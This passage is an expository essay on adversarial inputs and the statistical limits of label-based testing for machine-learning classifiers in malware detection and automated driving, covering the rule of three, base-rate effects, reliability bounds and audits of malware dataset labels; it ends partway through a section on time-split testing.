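# Adversarial environments and the limits of label-based testing for machine learning in security-critical settings

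## What a labelled test set measures, and what an attacker changes

Machine learning builds software from examples, for tasks where nobody can write down adequate rules. Many of these programs are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as malicious and harmless files, or parts of a camera image that show a pedestrian and parts that show a lamp post. Engineers usually judge a classifier by running it on examples whose answers people have already recorded and counting the errors. This test takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it is good enough for something like photo search. It is much less adequate for antivirus software and automated vehicles, where the errors that matter most come from very unusual inputs or from inputs that somebody has designed to cause them.

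People were preparing inputs to fool machine learning systems long before today's neural networks. Spammers, for instance, misspelled telltale words to get past statistical mail filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy separately published attacks on neural networks. Szegedy's group showed that changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow, who worked on that paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images, argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) for a wider meaning that does not require the change to be small. That meaning, which is the useful one for security, covers any input that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err.

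### Training and testing a classifier

Building a classifier starts with a collection of examples, each labelled with the answer recorded as correct. The engineer picks a type of mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers to bring the function's outputs as close to the labels as it can. A function that had only memorised the examples would score perfectly on them, so the engineer keeps some labelled examples out of training to use as the test set. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, define accuracy as the fraction of test inputs that a model processes correctly, and warn that it varies greatly with the choice of dataset. A system trained on curated photos may do well on other curated photos and badly on snapshots from people's phones.

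Accuracy is too coarse a measure for detectors, because a program that declared every file harmless would be highly accurate on a computer with one malicious file in a hundred thousand. Testers therefore report a detection rate, the share of malicious or otherwise relevant inputs the system catches, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means very little without the false-positive rate.

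The logic of the test is easy to write down. Let f be the model, x an input and y its label, and let the test set hold n examples. The measured error rate is

(1/n) × (number of test examples for which f(x) ≠ y).

This number estimates the probability that the model will err on the next input, provided that the test inputs and future inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that knowing one input doesn't help predict the next, and "identically distributed" means that every kind of input appears as often in use, on average, as it did in the test. When this assumption holds, the test is a good one, and statisticians can calculate a margin of error for the estimate.

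Even then, the error rate is an average. An error rate of 0.1% could come from failures on scattered unusual inputs or on every pedestrian in a wheelchair.

### Files and road scenes

Two systems will serve as running examples. The first is the malware classifier, a model that classifies programs and other files as malicious or benign. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public example with every step open to inspection. They gathered 3.2 million files that users first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it on its latest scan, and benign if none flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after submission. They discarded the files in between, so the dataset leaves out the cases on which the products could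 not agree.

The classifier scores a file without running it. A separate program first turns the file into 2,568 numbers, which record such things as its size, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 text patterns appear, what the header fields contain and whether the digital signature looks normal. The classifier is a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and their combined output is the score. Other malware classifiers take the raw bytes and learn their own features.

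Joyce and colleagues trained it on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks, half of them malicious. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the model detected 94.48% of the malicious files. It missed about 16,700 of 303,000 and flagged about 3,000 harmless files. That is respectable for an untuned benchmark, but many practical uses need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

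The second case, the perception stack, is harder to isolate. It consists of the parts of an automated vehicle that turn sensor data into a description of the road scene. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) supply the raw data and a localisation step works out where the vehicle is on its map. The perception module then detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

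A label here is typically a box that a person or program has drawn around an object, with a word such as "pedestrian" attached. Counting missed boxes gives a model-level result, meaning one measured on a single model's output. Whether the car stops in time is a system-level result, which depends on the behaviour of the whole product and can differ from the model-level one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that perception modules may be tuned to detection metrics that are only weakly related to planning. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement may have no consequences, while detecting one directly ahead half a second late may be fatal, even though the late detection is a success in a simple count of boxes.

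Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, once used separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. It has since consolidated them into fewer, larger models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An earlier company account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and proposes trajectories. A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

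Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, using networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Nebot and Berrio Perez are much more favourable to the end-to-end approach. If a network produces no intermediate list of objects, testers have nothing to compare with the label "pedestrian" and can judge only how the car drives.

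### Rare inputs, drift and adversarial inputs

A rare input is one that occurs in normal use, but so seldom that a test set contains few or no examples like it. This can happen even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, because a test set drawn from the right distribution may still be too small to include the event that matters.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult and unusual situations, such as furniture on the road or another vehicle cutting in. Automatic rules flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in three thousand of the original logs. This figure depends on the team's criteria. It may also be too low, because the rules used labels from Waymo's automatic detection and tracking software, and the search might have missed objects strange enough for that software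 to miss.

Drift is change over time in the inputs a system receives, so that old examples represent new ones less well. It can happen without an attacker. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of a model trained on images from one camera and used with another. Malware drifts faster than most kinds of data, which is why Joyce and colleagues split their files by date instead of at random. Their classifier performed well over the 12 test weeks as a whole, but did worse on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. They conclude that it handles new versions of known families better than new families.

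In Goodfellow's account, an attacker breaks both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The attacker favours unusual inputs, so the inputs are no longer identically distributed, and can resend any input that caused a mistake, so they are no longer independent. Suppose a model errs on one input in a thousand. Ordinary users will meet an error about once in a thousand tries. An attacker who keeps sending a failing input has an attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that produce the error the attacker wants) of 100%, while the error rate on the test set is still 0.1%.

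In ordinary use, inputs arrive regardless of how the model would classify them, but an attacker picks the input after seeing the system's answers or guessing them from a similar system. In May 2025 Dutch police, working with US and Finnish authorities, shut down AVCheck, a paid service that let malware developers check whether antivirus programs would detect their files. The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, described it as one of the largest such services in the world. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* said that criminals use these services to "refine their weapons against the world's toughest security systems". Police may overstate their own successes, and these announcements don't give a figure for how often files that passed the check went on to evade detection, but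 they are still good evidence that malware authors test their files against antivirus programs before using them.

Joyce and colleagues estimated how much worse a classifier performs on malicious files that antivirus products miss, using 6,315 that no product on VirusTotal had detected at first. On the ordinary test set, the classifier scored a randomly drawn malicious file above a randomly drawn harmless one 99.7% of the time. For the undetected files the figure was 95.4%, so it ranked the pair wrongly about fifteen times as often. They think this measure overstates performance when malicious files are scarce, and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how many flagged files are really malicious. It fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall is due only to the smaller share of malicious files, which was about one in fifty in the harder test compared with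 half in the ordinary one.

The new families scored 0.899 on the same measure even though they were even rarer, so they were clearly easier to catch than the files that every antivirus product had missed. Drift probably explains little of why those missed files were hard to detect, since they came from all 64 weeks, including the training period. If whoever wrote them was trying to evade anything, it was commercial antivirus software and not this model, so an attacker who targeted the model could presumably do better.

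### Testing and verification

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, draw two distinctions that also fit much of the later debate. The first is between testing, which means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects, and verification, which means giving strong reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide variety of conditions. The second is between covering only naturally occurring inputs and covering any input, including hostile ones.

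| | Naturally occurring inputs | Arbitrary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Errors counted on a test set | Errors counted on inputs altered by a known attack |
| Verification | Statistical bounds on the error rate | Proof that the answer stays the same for every input in a stated set |

Ordinary practice is in the top left. Goodfellow and Papernot think this is sufficient for traditional applications, but that security needs the bottom right, a proof usually called a certificate. Their central argument is that a tester who finds n inputs that make the system fail knows only that at least n such inputs exist, while security requires confidence that at most n exist. Testing gives a lower bound on failures where security needs an upper bound, and more testing of the same sort can only raise the lower bound. Testing with hostile inputs has the same limit, since a model that withstands a fast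 attack may fail against a slower, more thorough one.

When inputs are drawn at random from one distribution, a test does give a statistical upper bound on the error rate, since a high error rate becomes very improbable after enough trials with few errors. The lower-bound argument applies when the question is whether any failing input exists within the attacker's reach, because even a very large random sample reveals little about the inputs a determined person could find. Verification is not a ready alternative, because it requires someone to state the set of inputs to cover, and the systems that Goodfellow and Papernot reviewed could cover only a small neighbourhood around one example at a time. Goodfellow and Papernot also left open whether a model can be both fully robust and accurate.

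They also worried that a defence might survive a test only because the tester had programmed the attack badly. Their remedy was CleverHans, a shared library of standard attacks and defences. In the 2017 post they wrote that high accuracy against one of its attacks would show conclusively that a defence is strong. In the 2018 article with McDaniel they made the weaker, and surely correct, claim that it shows the defence overcomes this standard implementation of the attack.

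### What an attacker is free to do

Testing on arbitrary inputs is difficult in practice because somebody has to know the right answer for each one. Testers call whatever they use to detect a wrong output an oracle, whether it is a human label, a second system or a rule. Researchers on adversarial inputs found an easy way to get an oracle by taking an example with a known label and changing it so little that the label must still apply. Goodfellow describes this as a toy game for basic research, with little direct bearing on practical security, but many papers presented it as a security problem.

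In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected to the rules commonly used in research on defences. They found well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a compelling one.

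What attackers can do varies much more than those rules allow. Gilmer and colleagues rank the possibilities from most to least constrained. In the strictest case, the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. In the next, only the content must survive, as when a pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter and viewers put up with odd cropping. A person in disguise at a guarded entrance only needs to look unsuspicious, and may start from any face. A spammer or malware author can send anything that still delivers the advertisement or does the damage. In the least constrained case, someone who steals a phone with a face lock can present anything that unlocks it. Malware authors can change a program in countless ways without affecting its function, and they don't have to start from a randomly chosen file or change it only a little.

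The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples and train on them, and usually wins. If the defender moves first, the attacker adapts, and nobody had solved this case. Developers of antivirus software sold to the public mostly have to move first, although frequent updates mean that both sides move repeatedly.

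Researchers' favourite road-sign example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind. A car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, so a model's failure to read an altered sign does not show that the whole system would fail. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot had also made the danger in their own stop-sign example conditional on the car lacking failsafes such as a map of known sign locations. Waymo gives its vehicles detailed maps as an additional input.

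Gilmer and colleagues supported the argument with a small experiment on handwritten digits. They tested the best defence then available against slight changes by heavily altering only the background of each image, leaving the digit legible. The defended model got every image wrong. In a second trial they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and the median number of tries before an error was six. The experiment shows that a good result under one set of rules can carry over poorly to another, though digits are very different from road scenes.

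They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker tries unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it, and several published defences increased that error. They conclude that a defence should count as making a system less secure if it worsens ordinary accuracy.

Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. His position seems the stronger one for malware, because there is a market in services that make errors easy to find. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In his worked example, an image classifier with a particular defence is preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of its inputs are adversarial. That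 threshold depends on the attack used in the test, because a better attack could lower the accuracy of either model.

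## The statistics of rare and chosen inputs

Goodfellow's 7.1% threshold is calculated from measured error rates, so it can be no more accurate than those measurements. A test set measures common errors well but rare ones poorly. The problem is clearest when a test finds no errors, which is the best possible result.

### What an error-free test proves

Suppose a model fails on any given input with some unknown probability p, and has just passed n independent trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, this would be a remarkable run of luck, so the record is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and take as their upper bound the value of p at which a clean record has only a one-in-twenty chance:

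(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and the bound comes to about 3/n.

In medicine this is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon whose first 30 patients all survive a new operation can rule out only death rates above about 10%. Likewise, a malware classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 test examples could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 errors a day if it scans a million files daily.

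The "95% confidence" attached to this bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test.

If a horse on a motorway appears once in 100,000 inputs, the chance that 10,000 random inputs include none is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. A model that fails on every horse but makes no other errors would therefore pass about nine in ten such tests. The 3/n bound would still be correct, because the horses add only 1 in 100,000 to the overall error rate, and the test can only rule out rates above 3 in 10,000. The tester needs about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one horse.

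### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to automated vehicles, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of the 2016 report.

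This is the most favourable case, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and would have none only 5% of the time. Even a fleet ten times as safe would have at least one death over that distance about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if some failures occur.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
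|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the fleet were only 5% better than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. The calculation also treats the human rate as a known constant, but that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013, and many crashes and injuries go unreported.

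The right-hand columns are more encouraging, since a test programme can drive a few million miles. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the two rates rise and fall together, and a perception fault that appears only at high speed could add deaths while barely changing the crash rate. Even 275 million miles no longer seems out of reach, since Waymo alone has driven more than 200 million, though its system changed along the way. Kalra and Paddock were still right in 2016 that test-driving alone could not settle whether to allow the cars on the roads at all.

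### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers in aviation had met this problem a generation earlier. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from any one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

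Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait, on average, over a million years for one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

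One way around this, which Butler and Finelli considered, is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation standard, and that the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where a 3.7-fold increase in the mean time to failure took nearly twelve times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving a long tail of faults that rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini also report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000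 years of execution.

Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. If they are, and three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, a system that takes their majority vote fails only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A perception stack that checks its cameras against its lidar relies on a similar argument, so its makers have to show that conditions such as bad weather don't degrade both at once.

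Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A malware classifier is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because it can process stored files far faster than new ones arrive. But Butler and Finelli add that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about simulation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Computers had become fast enough for very long tests, and the doubt was now whether the oracle could be trusted.

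They also complained that readers had wrongly attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had argued that each kind of evidence has a limit that depends on the system and the budget. This is compatible with Ashmore (2014), who argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

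### Bringing prior evidence to the test

These calculations assume no prior knowledge, but engineers usually know something about a system they have built. The Bayesian approach represents that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach and found that it helped little. With a prior meant to express complete ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires either a billion hours of failure-free testing or a strong prior belief that the system is reliable. In one of their examples, the goal was a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasted a thousand hours, so the assessor had to more or less believe the system met the goal before testing began.

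Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, replied to the RAND study with a method that asks for less than a full prior. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no car's failure rate could fall. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the car. If no deaths occur, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate p that the assessor hopes to rule out. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

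n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

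So prior evidence can save a great deal of driving, but most of the confidence has to come from that evidence. In the 69-million-mile case, the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the test raises confidence that it is at least as safe as a human from 90% to 95%. After a single death, the same assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The assessor needs more because one death is very hard to reconcile with the near-perfect car they had mostly believed in. No amount of driving can support a bound below the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

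Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could come from safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. That is sensible, although such a subsystem still has to recognise when to step in. Zhao and colleagues also say that nobody has worked out how to justify priors as strong as automated driving would need. Their model assumes that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, even though developers keep changing the software.

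Some statisticians would object to the deliberate pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative", since a cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. They would have the assessor put everything known into the prior. For a safety case that a company presents to a regulator, the conservative method seems preferable, because the company has an obvious interest in choosing an optimistic prior and presenting it as knowledge.

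Conservative assessment is also hard to get right. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the assumption of independent tests and added a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that repeatedly decides during a journey whether to override the car's planned path. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Salako and Muhammad proved that if the log records failures but not their type, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

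Salako and Muhammad's example also shows that labels can be hard to assign in driving. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and their model leaves out errors in those reconstructed labels.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity also means that most of a detector's alarms can be false, even when the tester knows both error rates exactly. Take a malware classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that one file in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 files, 100 are malicious and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless files, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

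In general, if b is the base rate (the share of inputs that are malicious), d the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are true = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × q).

People tend to overlook the base rate b, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Test sets encourage this mistake because they often contain a far larger share of malicious files than a real computer would. In the EMBER2024 test, half the files were malicious, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of the files the classifier flagged were malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious and both error rates stayed the same, that share would fall below 9%.

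Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to software that searches a network's activity logs for break-ins. The paper imagined a site with a few dozen users that produced a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of true alarms from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. The paper acknowledges that its traffic figures are assumptions,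 but the conclusion holds even if they change substantially.

By the rule of three, a detector would have to process 300,000 harmless inputs without flagging any to demonstrate such a false-positive rate. The EMBER2024 test set contains about 303,000 harmless files, so it is barely large enough, and a few wrong labels among them would invalidate the result.

### Average error and worst-case error

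Every bound so far concerns an average over a fixed distribution of inputs. Butler and Finelli justify speaking of a program's failure rate by explaining that the program is either right or wrong on each input, and the randomness comes from the outside world that supplies the inputs. The probability p therefore depends on both the program and its environment. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software's reliability can differ greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

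An attacker is a change of environment of the worst kind. Write D for the distribution of ordinary inputs and A for the set of inputs that the attacker is able to produce. The two quantities of interest are

average error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when x comes from D,

worst-case error = 1 if f(x) ≠ y for any x in A, and 0 otherwise.

If a test on ten million inputs from D finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the average error is below about 3 in 10 million. The worst-case error may still be 1, and an attacker who finds a failing input can send it repeatedly, however rare it is under D. The failing input may even have zero probability under D. For example, if D is drawn from last year's files, no sample of any size will include a program written next month.

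An engineer could reasonably leave the faults that appear once in 5,000 years alone if the program faced only ordinary use. But their rarity offers no protection against an attacker who can find one by studying the program. Even blind search may be practical. If one candidate file in a million evades a classifier, an attacker with a private copy of the classifier needs about a million tries on average to find one, and any useful hint about where to look reduces that number.

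This argument has limits. A failing input is useful to an attacker only until the defender notices it, and an antivirus company can block a file within hours of receiving a sample. To repeat an input on the road, an attacker must recreate a physical scene while only partly controlling the light and distance. The result also depends heavily on what belongs in A, so Gilmer and colleagues want anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

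Evaluators could count attackers instead of inputs. If 30 independent teams attacked a system and all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of such teams below about 10%. This use of the rule is legitimate and probably underrated, but it assumes that future attackers resemble the hired teams in skill, time and motivation. It also assumes that attackers work separately, whereas real attackers sell and share what they find.

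### What more labels can cure

More labelled examples reduce uncertainty about common cases. If a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 random examples, its error rate is 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. A million examples would shrink the margin to about 0.02 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so each further digit of precision requires a hundred times as many labels.

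The rarer a condition is, the more random inputs a tester must label to measure how often a system fails on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating any failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, however common or rare they are. Suppose that a car's perception fails on 10% of horses on motorways. A tester would need 960 such horses to measure that rate and, if one input in 100,000 contains one, would have to label 96 million random inputs to find them. Searching the logs for horses would take far less labelling, as would importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Both methods require somebody to have thought of horses, or at least to have a search rule that can find them or a simulator that can produce them.

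A labeled test set also becomes less informative as the data drifts and as developers reuse it. A developer who adjusts the model after each look at the test set gradually fits it to those examples, so the 3/n bound no longer applies.

Labelling more ordinary inputs improves the estimate of a model's error rate on those inputs, but not on the ones an attacker chooses. Labelling the attacker's inputs would help more, but Goodfellow notes that having people label every attack image is slow and expensive. Also, the defender can label only the attacks already discovered, and the attacker can adapt to the retrained model.

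## Audits of labelled malware and driving datasets

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. But labels come from processes, such as a vote among antivirus products or a contractor's inspection of a photograph, that sometimes produce wrong labels. These processes also determine which inputs get a label. Researchers who audited malware and driving datasets found problems with both the labels and the selection of inputs, often among the unusual inputs that matter most.

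### How a file gets its label

An analyst can find out what a program does by taking it apart or by running it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and watching. Both methods are slow, and Li and Bertino (2025) report in *LFreeDA* that only a very small portion of new samples can be labelled this way. Labelling also has to continue as new malware families appear. In the Windows malware they studied from March to December 2024, 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

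Most researchers label malware by counting antivirus verdicts. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) point out in *Maat* that VirusTotal returns only the verdicts of its antivirus products, so researchers must decide how many are enough to label a file malicious. Joyce and colleagues chose five for EMBER2024. Among Android datasets, Piggybacking required a single verdict, while AMD required verdicts from half of all the products. For Drebin, an influential Android malware classifier, Daniel Arp and others required verdicts from two of ten products that they trusted.

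While testing their own detector, Salem and colleagues found that it had classified a loan calculator as harmless, although the Piggybacking dataset listed it as malicious. The app's code matched that of another app that Piggybacking listed as harmless. When VirusTotal last scanned the two apps in 2013, 14 antivirus products flagged the first and none flagged the second. In a new scan in 2018, 17 products flagged each app. Six months later the counts had fallen to 11 and 10, and several of the best-known products still flagged neither app. Both apps meet Piggybacking's criterion for malware, but neither meets AMD's.

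Salem and colleagues analysed 200 apps by hand to check how accurately the rules labelled them. On the newer half, thresholds of three or four verdicts gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or of half the products. But the accuracy of several rules shifted within four months, as products revised their verdicts and VirusTotal changed which products it included. The team's remedy was Maat, a model that learns how much weight to give each product, and it labelled apps more consistently than fixed thresholds did. Maat was trained on apps that at least half of the products had flagged and apps that none had, so it learned mostly from easy cases.

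### Apps that antivirus products disagree about

Many malware datasets leave out greyware, meaning files that only a few antivirus engines flag. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, measured how this omission affects test results. They took 28,800 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive that records how many VirusTotal engines flag each app. A third were harmless (no detections), a third greyware (one to six) and a third malicious (seven or more).

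Molina-Coronado and colleagues first varied the number of antivirus detections required to label an app malicious. With a threshold of one, Drebin caught 73% of the malicious apps and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of six, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 6%. The algorithm was the same, but the higher threshold had removed the harder cases from the data. They then trained a version of Drebin without greyware and tested it only on greyware. It flagged 30% of the apps with one detection and 85% of those with six. The model's output roughly followed the number of antivirus detections, as one would expect from a model trained on labels based on those detections.

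They also had VirusTotal scan every app again.

| Original label (9,600 apps each) | Harmless on re-scan | Greyware on re-scan | Malicious on re-scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,563 | 954 | 83 |
| Greyware | 2,613 | 4,284 | 2,703 |
| Malicious | 17 | 663 | 8,920 |

More than half of the greyware apps changed label, splitting almost evenly between harmless and malicious. Labelling them all malicious, or all harmless, would have been wrong for thousands of apps. The other labels were much more stable, and only 100 of 19,200 apps switched between harmless and malicious. This is reassuring, but a stable label can still be wrong if the products share a mistake.

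Even this small number of reversals matters for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms. Of the apps first labelled harmless, 83 (about 0.9%) ended up labelled malicious. If the later verdicts are right, a perfect detector tested against the original labels would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Many practical uses need a rate below 0.1%, and a test cannot demonstrate an error rate lower than that of its own labels.

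Malware datasets can also contain near-copies of the same app. Molina-Coronado and colleagues treated two apps as duplicates if they called the same Android functions equally often. Removing duplicates cut 4,800 malicious apps to 2,588, and 4,800 harmless ones to 4,291. Of eight detectors trained on the reduced data, six scored worse when duplicates were removed from the test set too. Copies are not independent trials, so a test set full of them provides less evidence than its size suggests, and the 3/n bound from the rule of three is too optimistic.

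### Testing on the future

Randomly splitting the data also makes malware classifiers look better than they are. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps in *TESSERACT*. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended version with the same title, using 259,230 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 232,843 are harmless, with no detections, and 26,387 are malicious, with at least four detections.

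Both studies report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and the score is low if either component is low.

Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test. First, every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family into the training data. In actual use, families appear that were not in the training data.

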